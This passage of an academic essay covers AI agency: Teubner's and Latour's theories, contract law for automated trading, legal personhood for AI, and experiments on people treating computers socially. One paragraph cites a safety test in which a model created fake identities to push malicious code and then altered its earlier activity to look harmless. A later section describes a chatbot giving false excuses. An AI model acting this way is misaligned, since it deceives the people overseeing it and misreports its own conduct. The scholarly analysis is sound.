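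For example, suppose that cod stop returning to a bay, contrary to the biologists' model. The fish can't protest, but the biologists' surveys give them a voice, in Latour's phrase, and fishermen, canneries and ministers have to change their plans. The cod can't negotiate a quota either, so Latour also introduced "hybrids", associations of people and non-humans. The cod, the biologists and a conservation society might form one. Teubner argues that a hybrid is more than the people in it, because the non-humans keep disturbing what those people think and want. If the next survey finds even fewer fish, the society will demand a lower quota, whatever its members had planned. Teubner compares the people in a hybrid to managers, who act for the company rather than for themselves.

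Like Latour and unlike Luhmann, Teubner extends action beyond people and organisations. Luhmann could reply that organisations deserve to count as actors because collective action has succeeded historically, whereas putting rats on trial achieved nothing. Teubner answers that people already personify other things, and that the ecological crisis has made political choices so uncertain that societies may need to experiment.

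Teubner argues that law, politics and the economy each have their own criteria for admitting new actors, so the same thing can be an actor in one and not in another. He disagrees here with Latour, who imagined a single collective that debates the candidates and decides. Early in the twentieth century, labour unions were powerful in politics but had no legal personality, while the corporations they faced were full legal persons. A trading program may likewise become an actor in some markets but not in politics or religion.

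Teubner also narrows Latour's class of actors. He thinks interaction is likely to succeed only with things that can handle a primitive kind of meaning, such as adaptable software and domesticated animals. This is sensible, but it brings back the properties he had set aside. Attribution may make something an actor, but whether the attribution is useful depends partly on what the thing can do.

### Contracts without a meeting of minds

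Lawyers face a practical version of this problem when programs make contracts. In the traditional view, a contract requires a meeting of minds. If a supermarket's program orders coffee and the wholesaler's program accepts, no mind has considered the sale.

Machines raised a similar problem long before computers did. In a 1971 English case about a ticket machine at a car park, Lord Denning reasoned that the owner makes an offer by holding the machine out as ready to take money, and that the driver accepts it by paying. The owner's intention is general and formed in advance. German lawyers had more trouble with tram passengers. Some argued that boarding the tram created a contract even without any intention to make one, a theory one critic called a nuclear bomb of legal thought. According to Teubner, the usual answer now is that the passenger has gained something unjustly and must pay its price,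 the fare.

American law deals with programs more directly. Under section 14 of the *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999), a model statute for the states, the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract by interacting, even if no individual knew what the agents were doing or reviewed the terms. An electronic agent is roughly a program that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a person's review. A person can also form a contract by interacting with a program. Under the West Virginia Legislature's *Automated transaction*, this can happen when the person does something they are free to refuse, knowing that it will cause the program to complete the transaction. The law firm Proskauer reports in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* that every state except New York has adopted the Act.

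The rule is meant to stop a firm from escaping a contract by arguing that nobody intended it. The Act does this by removing the need for anyone to have a specific intention at the moment of sale, without supposing that the program has intentions. The parties to the contract are still the firms. The term "electronic agent" can mislead because the program, unlike a human agent such as a broker, is not a legal person and owes no duties to anyone.

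### Whose knowledge counts when programs trade

Some rules of contract law depend on what a party knew, so lawyers have to find someone who could have known it. The Singapore Court of Appeal's *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020) concerned trades between programs on a cryptocurrency exchange run by Quoine. One of the traders was the firm B2C2. Maxime Boonen, one of its directors, had written most of its trading program, which calculated its prices from other orders on the exchange. In case there were too few orders, Boonen gave the program a fallback price of ten bitcoins for each ether it sold. The market price was about 0.04 bitcoins. He wanted to make sure the program always had a price, and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened.

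In April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords on its exchange and forgot to update its own trading program, which placed most of the orders that kept the market going, so orders became scarce. Quoine's system calculated that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it, and automatically bought ether for them at the best price available, which was B2C2's. B2C2 sold about 309 ether in thirteen trades for about 3,093 bitcoins, when it would have received about 12 at the market rate. Quoine discovered the trades the next day and cancelled them, and B2C2 sued.

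Quoine argued that B2C2 had exploited a mistake by the customers, which can invalidate a contract. But nobody at B2C2 knew about the trades when they took place. The court quoted two academic critics, Low and Mik, who saw a dilemma. If only a firm's knowledge at the moment of contracting counts, a firm that trades by program can never be guilty of exploiting a mistake. Yet it seems unrealistic to say that a programmer knew about a mistake that hadn't happened yet.

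A majority of the judges decided that the relevant state of mind was the programmer's, from when he wrote the program until the contract was formed. They asked whether he knew, or ought to have known, that only someone acting under a mistake would accept the price, and whether he meant to take advantage of that. He did not have to foresee the particular accident. It would also count if he learned of a mistake later and let the program run to profit from it.

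Boonen had not thought about customers who trade with borrowed money, and he considered trades at his fallback price unlikely. The morning after the trades, he emailed Quoine with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently", which suggests that he had not set a trap. The court also thought the customers had been mistaken about how the exchange would operate rather than about the terms of the contracts, since the programs had operated as their designers intended. It held Quoine liable for breach of contract. One of the five judges, Jonathan Mance, dissented because he thought any reasonable trader who saw such prices would have recognised a fundamental error.

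The majority rejected Quoine's proposal to ask what the traders would have agreed if they had met face to face just before the deal. The traders had chosen to trade by program and had not bargained for a right to review the results. This seems fair to traders who understood the risk, but less fair to the two customers, whose orders the exchange placed without asking them.

The judgment also depends on B2C2's program being deterministic: the same input always produces the same output. The court could therefore trace the price to a decision of Boonen's. If an AI agent based on a language model had proposed the price, the engineers who trained the model might never have thought about ether, and the trader who used it might have told it only to make money. A later article, *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law*, discusses such cases under Singapore law.

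### When software does something unexpected

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024 and published it with a guide (UNCITRAL, 2025). It applies to both deterministic and non-deterministic systems. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly recommended that states consider it, but it binds nobody until a state enacts it.

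Under article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed what an automated system did to form it. Article 7 attributes the system's actions according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they haven't agreed on one, it attributes the actions to the person who uses the system for that purpose, who can't disown them merely because the result was unexpected.

Article 8, which is optional, limits this. The other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user did not expect it. For example, if the supermarket's program orders five million sacks of coffee instead of five hundred, the wholesaler should realise that something is wrong.

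In the Quoine case, the result under this article might depend on when B2C2 needed to know that the two customers could hardly have expected to pay 250 times the market price. B2C2 did not know this when the trades took place, but Boonen apparently realised the next morning that something had gone badly wrong. The article does not state when the other party must have had the knowledge, so businesses may prefer to settle such points in advance. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft terms they could use, though the European Law Institute has not yet approved them.

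In 2024 a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v Air Canada*. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot answered that he could travel first and apply for the reduction within ninety days of buying his ticket. Another page of the airline's website ruled this out, and Air Canada refused to refund the difference. It argued that it was not liable for information its chatbot had provided.

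The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions, and called the argument remarkable. It ordered Air Canada to pay about 650 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. It found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had taken too little care over the accuracy of its website, so it did not have to find that the chatbot had made a binding promise. Such tribunals do not set precedents for other courts, but the reasoning is hard to fault. The tribunal treated the chatbot's answer as the company's own, just as readers treat a press officer's denial. If it had accepted the airline's argument, Moffatt would have had a claim against a chatbot that had no money to pay him.

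### Legal persons, legal agents and moral agents

None of these rules makes software a legal person with rights and duties of its own. Whether software could have legal agency without moral agency is a separate question. Fourie combines the distinction between legal and moral agency with two others, between individuals and collectives and between human and non-human agents. This produces eight types of agency:

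| Type of agency | Example | Fourie's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Individual, moral, human | An adult who deserves blame | Conventional |
| Individual, legal, human | An adult who signs a contract | Conventional |
| Collective, legal, non-human | A corporation that sues | Conventional |
| Collective, moral, human | A people blamed for a war | Contested |
| Collective, legal, human | A people that owes reparations | Contested |
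| Collective, moral, non-human | A corporation that deserves blame | Contested |
| Individual, legal, non-human | An animal or AI system that acts in law | Controversial |
| Individual, moral, non-human | An AI system that deserves blame | Controversial |

The typology separates questions that people often treat as one. Someone can reject the last row, as Fourie is inclined to do, and still consider the one above it. Fourie thinks we may have reason to consider it when we cannot trace an AI system's actions to any particular human decision. He cites a UK AI Security Institute report on a test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 model created several fake identities and tried to get a software maintainer to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. Fourie suggests that legal agency for such systems could add a layer of accountability alongside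 the responsibility of developers and users.

Someone else could still answer for what a system does. UNCITRAL's rule already binds the user to a system's unexpected actions, at least for contracts, and a legislature could make developers liable for harm to strangers without treating the system as an agent. The typology also counts an AI system as an individual, although a company can run thousands of copies of one model at once. A court would first have to decide whether the defendant was the model, one copy or the copy's record of a single task.

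The law could give software some legal powers without making it a full legal person. In his 2007 lecture, Teubner points out that the law already distinguishes mere interests from full rights, and limited from full capacity to act. In later work, he proposes a partial legal capacity for autonomous software. Since such software acts for other people's purposes, he sees no need to let it own property. He would let it act as a representative that can bind the person or company using it. If it causes harm by a wrong decision, he thinks its user should be liable, much as an employer is for an employee.

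The difference would matter if the supermarket limited its program to orders of €10,000, the wholesaler knew this, and the program ordered coffee worth €100,000. If the program is only a tool, the order is the supermarket's own, and the supermarket needs a special rule like UNCITRAL's article 8 to escape it. If the program is a representative, it has exceeded its authority, and the wholesaler cannot enforce the order. Partial capacity might also help people harmed by software, because they could compare what the program did with what a competent program would have done, instead of having to find a careless programmer. But legislators could write both rules without giving software any status, so the main argument for partial capacity is that it fits into the existing law of agency.

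Legislators have shown little interest in making AI systems legal persons. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a status of "electronic person" for the most sophisticated robots, but the Commission did not take up the idea. In the United States, Idaho ruled out legal personhood for AI in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Their laws also exclude animals and features of the natural environment. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 proposed to deny AI systems legal personhood and declare them nonsentient. Lack of sentience is a weak reason to deny them legal personhood, since corporations are legal persons and most people think that corporations feel nothing.

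A better reason is that personhood can protect the wrong party. A firm could put its AI agent into a separate legal person with few assets and leave victims to seek compensation from that person. Teubner saw a broadly similar danger. He argues that people give animals rights to protect them from human society, but that society has to protect itself from electronic agents when people make them into actors.

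### Whether attribution can make anything an actor

If attribution is enough to make something an actor, anything might become one. Sailors blame the sea, and investors call the bond market nervous. *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) faces this objection because it proposes treating some AI systems as a fourth kind of societal actor, beside people, the state and enterprises. It makes no claim about consciousness or legal personhood. It argues that companies and states came to count as actors because other people had to negotiate with them and hold them to account, and that something similar is happening with AI.

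Under Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' test, something functions as an actor when others must orient their behaviour around its operations, must treat what it produces as decisions that require a response, and cannot easily bypass or override it. When a fraud-detection system freezes a bank account, for example, the customer has to respond. Markets, media and cultures also shape what people do, but the researchers exclude them because they have no clear boundaries and produce no specific decisions that anyone could trace to them.

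This rules out the bond market, but a traffic light seems to qualify. It has clear boundaries and definite outputs, and drivers arrange their behaviour around it, treat red as an instruction and cannot easily override it. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could reply that AI systems have four further qualities: they combine information from many sources, embody judgements about what matters, work in ways that even their designers do not fully understand, and become hard to remove once institutions depend on them. A simple traffic light has few of these qualities. But this reply would make being an actor depend on the system's properties as well as on how others respond to it.

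In the example of the frozen account, a customer who wants her money back complains to the bank, which chose the system and can unfreeze the account. If the bank's staff reply that the system decided and they can do nothing, calling the system an actor describes her experience accurately, but it may also help the bank avoid her complaint. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want to make such gaps in responsibility visible, but a bank could use their terms to excuse them.

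The objection applies to abilities but not to statuses. Anything a court treats as a defendant is one, because being a defendant consists in that treatment. Teubner accepts this for the rats at Autun, who in his terms were the legal actors, while Chassenée only acted on their behalf. But sending the rats a summons could not enable them to read it. Similarly, whether a program can keep to an agreement, or change what it does after someone objects, depends on the program and not on what others call it.

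A status may still be useful when its holder lacks the matching abilities, if someone else can act on it. For example, a guardian can look after a house that a newborn owns. The rats had a lawyer, but nobody could have made them pay for the barley or leave the next crop alone, so even a conviction would have done little for the farmers.

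## Computers in the laboratory: why people treat machines socially, and what that shows

A wholesaler may deliberately bargain with an ordering program as if it could understand her, because doing so helps her decide what to offer. In the 1990s, Clifford Nass and his colleagues at Stanford University found that people also treat computers socially without meaning to, and deny it when asked. They summed up their results in the phrase "computers are social actors".

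### Good manners towards a tutoring program

Their best-known experiment relies on a rule of politeness, which Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrate with a telephone call. If one of them rang a reader to ask how she liked their book, she would probably say it was fine, but she might be more critical if somebody else rang. A computer that asks people to rate its own work is in the same position as the author on the phone, so Nass and his colleagues tested whether people would be polite to it too.

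In the 1994 study, thirty Stanford students each worked with a desktop computer. Heyselaar, who later repeated the procedure, describes it in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (2023). The computer displayed twenty facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and the student indicated how much she already knew about each. It then gave her a test of twelve questions and displayed a score of eight correct answers. After each question, it also displayed praise for its own performance, such as for providing very useful facts. In reality, every student saw the same facts and got the same marks. The program's text referred to the machine as "this computer", never "I", and did not mention feelings.

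Finally, the students rated the session on adjectives such as "helpful", "fair" and "warm". Ten answered on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper. The average rating was 5.6 on the same computer and 4.5 on the other one, although where the students answered should not have mattered if they were judging only how well the program had worked. Ratings on the same computer also varied less, which Nass and his colleagues took as a sign of white lies, because honest answers tend to differ more. *Are people polite to computers?* reports the same pattern in thirty people who used a computer with a voice.

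Ten people per group is very few. The study also compared computers only with each other, so it could not show that people are as polite to a computer as to a human tutor.

### Teammates in the desert

Nass, Fogg and Moon (1996), in *Can computers be teammates?*, asked 56 students to imagine being stranded in a desert and to rank twelve items, including water, a pistol and a mirror, by importance for survival. Each student then discussed the items with a computer and ranked them again. The researchers told half of the students that they and the "blue computer" were the blue team, and the other half that they were working as individuals. Within each half, some students expected the same evaluation as the computer, and others expected to be judged on their own work alone.

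The team label made no difference. But the students who expected to share the computer's evaluation felt more like its teammates and changed their rankings more to match its own. They also found its information better and friendlier, although every student received the same information. Prudence might explain why they took advice from a computer whose result they would share, but it hardly explains why they found the same information friendlier.

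The computer produced its ranking by applying a fixed rule to the student's ranking, not from any views about deserts. For example, it always ranked the student's second choice fifth.

### Habit without belief

Reeves and Nass explain these results by evolution. For nearly all of human history, only living creatures, mostly other people, behaved socially, so our ancestors never needed to check whether something that praised them or asked them questions was a person. When a computer gives similar cues, people automatically react as they would to a person. Nass and Moon describe politeness and reciprocity towards computers as "overlearned" behaviour, habits so well practised that people follow them without considering whether they suit the situation.

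Nass and colleagues write that users know computers do not warrant social treatment, and the theory does not say that people believe computers have feelings. They contrast their results with the case of someone who yells at her car briefly and knows she is doing it. In the desert experiment, the students responded socially for the whole session of about fifty minutes without noticing it.

An experiment suggests that people who treat a computer socially are responding to the computer itself rather than to whoever wrote the program. Sundar and Nass (2000), in *Source orientation in human-computer interaction*, gave all participants the same interaction but told some that they were dealing with a computer and others that they were dealing with its programmers. The two groups responded differently, which should not have happened if people were thinking of the programmers in both cases.

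### When the effect disappeared

In 2022, at Radboud University in the Netherlands, Heyselaar ran what she describes as the first direct replication of the politeness study. She used the original scripts but left out the paper questionnaire. Her participants were mostly in their early twenties.

| | Participants | Same computer | Different computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, 1994 | 20 | 5.6 | 4.5 |
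| Heyselaar | 132 | 5.7 | 5.7 |

Heyselaar no longer found the difference, although her sample gave her about an 80% chance of detecting an effect only a third as large as the original. She suggests that people respond socially to a technology while it is new and stop as they get used to it. The students of the early 1990s mostly used computers for email and word processing, and a computer that commented on its own performance would have surprised them. If she is right, people may eventually stop responding socially to chatbots too.

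The other evidence for this explanation is mixed. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, a preprint, reports that adults under thirty no longer show the effect but that people between 43 and 51 do, and it attributes the difference to familiarity. But people in their forties have used desktop computers for longer than anyone in their twenties, so the relevant familiarity would have to come from growing up with them. *The Media Equation Does Not Always Apply* describes 25 people who tried out handheld computers and a smartphone. None of them had used a handheld computer before, yet they made more negative comments about the device when it was present.

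Heyselaar also considers whether her participants assumed that the two computers were connected and so were polite on both. Her figures fit this fairly well, because only the rating on the second computer rose. However, students in California and the Netherlands, thirty years apart, may have liked the program to different degrees. The original effect may also have been smaller than it seemed, since small studies that find an effect tend to exaggerate it.

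Earlier researchers had found that people do not treat computers exactly as they treat each other. In Shechtman and Horowitz's *Media Inequality in Conversation*, people who held a text conversation with a program behaved differently if they believed that a person was replying. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) found that people took more care over the impression they made on an interviewer they thought was human. The 1990s experiments therefore support the claim that people apply some social rules to some computers.

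### A month with a chatbot

A chatbot gives many more social cues than the tutoring program did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) notes that the early experiments typically involved a single session with a computer that followed fixed rules, whereas today's chatbots can adapt to their users. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* accepts Heyselaar's result but predicts that people will keep treating chatbots socially while the technology is still emerging. For many people it still is. About half of American adults did not use chatbots in February 2026, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026).

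*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of how people respond over time. The researchers found a pattern in the internal activity of one language model, Llama-3.1-70B, that made its replies more or less "relationship-seeking". By adding or subtracting this pattern in different amounts, they made five versions of the model. The warmest version's replies included jokes, expressions of emotion and claims of personal experiences, while the coldest version's were formal and distant. The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to these versions for short conversations every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

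At the end, 44% of participants chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI. The odds of doing so were about twice as high after a month as after one conversation, though Kirk and colleagues did not assign people to the two groups at random. People also became sadder about ending their conversations as the month went on, especially with the warmer versions. They became more attached to the warm versions even though, as Heyselaar's explanation would predict, they also tired of them. The warm versions' advantage in how engaging people found them fell from 11 points out of 100 to 4.

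People judge language models by somewhat different standards from those they apply to humans. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) reports experiments in which 2,658 people judged how acceptable various ways of dividing money were. They disapproved more of a division that favoured the divider when a language model had made it on someone's behalf than when a human had. They also thought it more acceptable to reject a generous offer if it came from a language model.

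### How many people think that chatbots feel something

The University of Waterloo's *Is AI conscious?* describes a survey of 300 Americans by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, in which two-thirds thought ChatGPT had some degree of consciousness. The more people used it, the more consciousness they attributed to it. In a survey by Dreksler and colleagues, the typical respondent from the American public put the chance that any AI system had subjective experience at 5%. These results may not conflict, because the surveys asked different questions. Someone who thinks there is a small chance that ChatGPT feels something might well say it has "some degree" of consciousness.

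People who call a chatbot conscious may also be expressing different mental states. One person may be stating a settled belief and another describing an impression. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (2026) notes that researchers have not systematically investigated which mental states people are expressing.

Kirk and colleagues asked people separately whether AI seems conscious and whether it really is. After a month, those who had talked to the warmer versions scored 11 points higher on the first question and 5 points higher on the second than those who had talked to the colder ones. Most people in the study still thought that AI is not conscious. A single conversation had no clear effect on whether they thought it really is. These results help to interpret Colombatto and Fleming's survey, which could not show whether using ChatGPT makes people think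 it is conscious or whether people who already think so use it more. Repeated use can change what people believe, at least with a warm chatbot.

### What a reaction can show about a machine

Reeves and Nass also apply their theory to pictures. When something on a screen moves towards viewers, it attracts their attention as it would in the street, but nobody infers that it is about to hit them. Similarly, Nass and Moon report that people thought a "specialist" television set provided better content than a general one. This result is evidence of people's respect for specialists, not of anything about television sets.

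A reaction is evidence about a machine only to the extent that people would have reacted differently if the machine had been different. The goodbyes are evidence that a chatbot feels something only if people are more likely to say goodbye to a chatbot that does than to one that doesn't. If 44% would say goodbye in either case, the goodbyes should not change our estimate of whether the chatbot feels anything.

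The experiments suggest that the two probabilities are close, because the cues are enough to produce the reaction. Students were polite to a program that did little more than display prepared text. Kirk and colleagues changed what people believed about AI by changing how one model talked. A claim that the warm versions were more conscious would need a reason other than people's answers.

The same cues are better evidence when they come from a human. A child who cries is probably in pain, because pain makes children cry. A language model can produce the words of someone in pain because people wrote such words in the texts it was trained on, and it could do so whether or not it felt anything.

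The evidence we need about a machine depends on which kind of social actor it is supposed to be. To test whether the computer in the desert experiment had a view about water, we could tell it that there is a spring nearby and see whether it ranks water lower. It would not, because its ranking depended only on the student's. A current chatbot probably would, and this would be some evidence that it represents the situation, regardless of how people felt about the chatbot, though it would not settle whether the chatbot feels anything.

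*Talking Past the Machine* (2026) cites a study in which language models gave worse answers to impolite requests. The paper's explanation is that models reproduce patterns in their training data, where rudeness often goes with poor cooperation. This is simpler than supposing that rudeness hurt the model. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that the effect of a user's tone varies from one generation of models to the next.

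### Whether standing comes from the relation itself

Under this approach, people first ask what a machine is and then decide how they ought to treat it. The philosophers Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel think this order is wrong. They argue that moral standing, the status of something whose treatment matters for its own sake, arises in people's relations with that thing. *I saw it on YouTube* (Küster et al., 2020), which Gunkel co-wrote, starts from the observation that whenever we deal with something, we have to distinguish between another social subject and a mere thing.

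One argument for the relational view is that nobody can check whether another being is conscious, so if standing depended on consciousness, we could not be sure that anyone else had it. In practice, we greet our neighbours without testing them first. Gunkel also draws on the philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who held that meeting another person puts us under an obligation before we know anything about what that person is like. Another argument, similar to Teubner's point about slaves and women, is that people have often chosen the property that was supposed to matter, such as reason, in a way that excluded someone.

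On this view, someone who says goodbye to a chatbot has not made a mistake about its inner life, because she is not claiming anything about it. Coeckelbergh and Gunkel can accept that people's reactions are weak evidence that a machine feels anything, as the experiments imply, because they do not infer feeling from those reactions.

The experiments are a bigger problem for the claim that the relation itself creates moral standing. If people's actual responses were enough, a company could raise its chatbot's standing by making it moderately warmer, the setting at which Kirk and colleagues found the strongest attachment. A desktop computer might also have some standing with a 48-year-old woman but none with her 20-year-old son, if they responded to it differently.

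Coeckelbergh and Gunkel could answer that they don't mean just any response, and that people can criticise and improve the relations they are in. But then they need to explain what makes one relation better than another. When a slave owner treats a man as a thing, part of the wrong is obviously that the man suffers and the owner ignores it. The man's suffering is a fact about him, and it would remain one even if everybody around him agreed with the owner.

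The relational view is more convincing about courtesy than about harm. Customs alone may determine whether it is rude to leave a chatbot without saying goodbye, but deleting the chatbot seems to wrong it only if deletion makes it worse off.

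## The chatbot: whether its sentences are its own contributions to a conversation

People who say goodbye to a chatbot behave as if they had been talking to somebody. Looking at a conversation that went wrong helps show what the chatbot itself contributed. *Chatbot apologies* (Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz, 2025) reports one from November 2024. The chatbot, from the search company DuckDuckGo, ran on Meta's language model Llama 3.1.

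The user asked for links to the chatbot's sources. It replied that it could not provide any, suggested some search terms, and apologised for the inconvenience. Asked why, it said that links might violate copyright or look like an endorsement, and apologised again in the same words. When the user objected that these excuses made no sense, it said instead that its training data contained no web addresses and that it had instructions not to give direct links. It added, "I shouldn't have made any claims about copyright infringement or neutrality", and apologised for the confusion.

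The copyright excuse is hard to believe, since DuckDuckGo's search engine displays links. The new explanation is also doubtful, because language models learn largely from web pages, many of which include web addresses in their text.

Probably nobody at DuckDuckGo believed that links might violate copyright, and nobody there chose the sentence the user received. Meta's engineers trained the model but knew nothing of the conversation. The people whose texts the model learned from had written about copyright for their own purposes. So if anyone or anything told the user that links might violate copyright, it was the program.

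### Talking to the algorithm

In 2017 Elena Esposito left open whether algorithms are partners in communication. In *Beyond Artificial Intelligence* (2025), she says that they are. Someone who uses a search engine ends up reading pages that other people wrote, whereas a chatbot user gets a reply tailored to her request. In many cases nobody had thought of that reply or put it in that form before, so the people who wrote the training texts can't be her partners. Esposito concludes that the user's partner is the algorithm.

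She does not think the algorithm understands anything. People contribute their intelligence by writing the texts the program learns from, tuning its behaviour, and giving feedback on its answers. The program finds patterns in all this and returns them in a form that users can make sense of.

The user's objection shows that Luhmann's information, utterance and understanding were all present. Calling a sentence an excuse means distinguishing its content from the act of saying it and suspecting a motive for the act, which nobody does with a wrong thermometer reading.

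A system can produce a novel reply without being a partner in communication. A pocket calculator can multiply two numbers that nobody has multiplied before, yet few people would say they had been communicating with it. The chatbot differs because the user can treat its reply as an utterance, object to it, and get an answer to the objection. Esposito's case is stronger if it rests on this continued exchange rather than on novelty.

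### What a machine would need in order to join in

Years before chatbots like this one existed, Dirk Baecker, another sociologist in Luhmann's tradition, considered what machines would need to communicate. He says in *Who Qualifies for Communication?* that a participant must be able to compare a message with the others that might have come instead. He takes this idea from Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who measured the information in a message by its improbability. A message with probability p carries −log₂ p bits, so a reply that the receiver gave a one-in-two chance carries one bit, and a reply given a one-in-eight chance carries three.

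A language model can calculate how probable each word of a user's message was, given the words before it, which Luhmann's card index could not do. The user can therefore surprise the model, at least in Shannon's sense.

Baecker also requires that messages refer to one another and that participants be aware of each other. He suggests that a practical sign of this is that participants correct their mistakes because others have pointed them out. The DuckDuckGo chatbot seems to pass this test, since it withdrew its claim about copyright after the user objected.

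Another exchange reported by Magnus and colleagues makes this sign look less reliable. A user began a conversation with Microsoft's Copilot by claiming that a wrong answer a few days earlier had cost him $130. Copilot replied that it was really sorry and asked what the topic had been. It evidently had no record of the error, and would presumably have apologised even if he had invented it. Admitting every alleged fault isn't the same as correcting errors, so a more informative test would be to tell a chatbot that a true statement is false and see whether it stands by the statement.

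Baecker names three characteristics that qualify human beings for communication and that a machine might also have:

- Independence: a person has her own memories and expectations and can walk away at any moment, so the others have to reckon with her leaving.
- Self-reference: she can refer both to the conversation and to herself.
- Complexity: nobody can fully understand her, so the others can only control their own part in dealing with her.

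A chatbot is complex enough, since even its developers can't follow in detail how it arrives at a sentence. Its independence is much weaker, because although it can refuse a request, it generally answers whatever it receives and has no other activity to return to. Self-reference is harder to judge. The DuckDuckGo chatbot referred to its own earlier claims and to its training, but a program can produce words about itself without knowing anything about itself. When a user asked Google's Gemini why the surgeon in its story was a man, it attributed this to "a subconscious bias on my part", which implies a conscious mind that the program may not have.

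Baecker reports Luhmann's hypothesis that computers might one day take part in communication as human minds do. But Luhmann thought this unlikely, because computers would have to deal with ignorance as well as knowledge. People ask questions because they don't know something, and sometimes they talk to keep others from finding something out.

The DuckDuckGo chatbot dealt with ignorance badly. It apparently had no information about why it could not give links, but it offered reasons anyway. It admitted that it had no insight into the policy only after the user objected to those reasons. Copilot did better when it identified the topic as the missing information and asked for it. Luhmann's doubt therefore seems too strong, at least if asking the right question is enough.

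### Whether the program makes sense of anything

Teubner reports that Luhmann had a more basic reservation, which was that artificial intelligence manipulates symbols without forming meaning. Zönnchen, Dzhimova and Socher (2025), in *From intelligence to autopoiesis*, examine whether this is still true of language models. In Luhmann's theory, making sense of something means selecting one possibility while others remain in view. Minds and conversations both do this, and he called both autopoietic, or self-producing.

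An ordinary program follows instructions and could not have done anything else. If a clock shows the wrong time, its owner thinks it is broken, not creative. Zönnchen and colleagues accept that a language model is different, because nobody wrote down what it should reply. It learned from texts whose authors could have written something else, so its output reflects their choices. But the model doesn't produce itself, because engineers build it, it depends on outside input, and it can't renew its own parts.

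They also think the chatbot lacks what Luhmann called re-entry, in which a system applies the distinction between itself and its environment to its own operations. The immune system, for example, distinguishes the body's cells from invaders, but it does not observe itself doing so. A scientist, by contrast, can ask how she distinguishes true results from false ones and change her method.

A language model can refer to its earlier sentences because the software feeds them back to it as input. If a user asks it to reason step by step, it may write "Is this step correct?" and then revise the step. Zönnchen and colleagues call this a rudimentary form of self-reference, since the check affects what follows. But they deny that the model is really asking itself anything, because the question is only the most plausible continuation of the text. Re-entry would require the model to treat its own way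 of producing text as one possibility among others and change it accordingly. They are very sceptical that any model will do this, though they don't rule it out.

Calling a chatbot's sentence "only the most plausible continuation" describes how the words came about, but doesn't show that the sentence isn't the chatbot's own contribution. One could likewise describe a person's question as the result of neurons firing without showing that she wasn't asking it. The point about self-production is stronger. Paul goes on thinking about the toast after Ruth leaves the breakfast table, whereas a chatbot does no more thinking or even computing about a conversation after the user stops typing, until the next message arrives.

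Zönnchen and colleagues say that language models compute rather than communicate or think, yet they call them communication partners. This is consistent with Luhmann's theory, in which minds don't communicate either. A chatbot can therefore take part in communication without making sense of anything, provided that people make sense of what it produces. Zönnchen and colleagues compare the chatbot to a computerised version of Luhmann's card index. Like Esposito, they think it gives users the impression of a partner who could have chosen otherwise.

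### Keeping score

The user's objection prolonged the exchange, but it was also a request for better reasons. Luhmann's theory can describe how the conversation continued, but not whether anybody owed the user a reason. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, tries to fill this gap with the work of the American philosopher Robert Brandom. For Brandom, speaking is part of a game of giving and asking for reasons, in which each player keeps score of what the others have committed themselves to and whether they are entitled to it.

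Suppose a librarian tells a visitor that she can't email him an article because of copyright. By asserting this, she commits herself to the claim and to what follows from it, for instance that she can't email the article to the next visitor either. To be entitled to the claim, she needs grounds, such as the terms of the publisher's licence. As long as nobody questions the claim, the visitor can rely on it and repeat it to others.

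But he may challenge her by saying that the library emailed him another article from the same journal last week. She must then give her grounds for the claim or withdraw it. If she withdraws it, he will be slower to believe her about copyright and will expect her not to repeat it to anyone else. She keeps score of him too, since his objection commits him to having received the earlier article, and she can ask to see the email.

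According to Fenoglio, only one side keeps score when a person talks to a language model. He calls this asymmetric communication and defines it by three conditions:

- Only the human receiver enforces standards of correctness.
- Only human beings bear commitments and are accountable.
- The standing of an output depends entirely on what people do with it. An answer that nobody reads has none, and one that a reader rejects counts only as a rejected move.

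Fenoglio infers that "hallucination", the usual word for a chatbot's false statements, is misleading. On this view, a program that has made no commitment to the truth can't fail to meet one, so the failure arises only when a reader expects truth from its output. This goes too far, because a map that shows a bridge where there is none is wrong even before anyone reads it, and the map has made no commitments either. Likewise, the chatbot's sentence about copyright was false whether or not anybody had vouched for it.

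The condition about uptake doesn't distinguish chatbots from people very well, because in Luhmann's theory a letter lost in the post communicates nothing, whoever wrote it. The condition about correctness is also less clear than it looks, since a program that writes code can run a test and fix its own mistake before anyone reads the result. Fenoglio would answer that people decided what counts as a mistake, but the librarian also learned from other people what counts as a breach of copyright.

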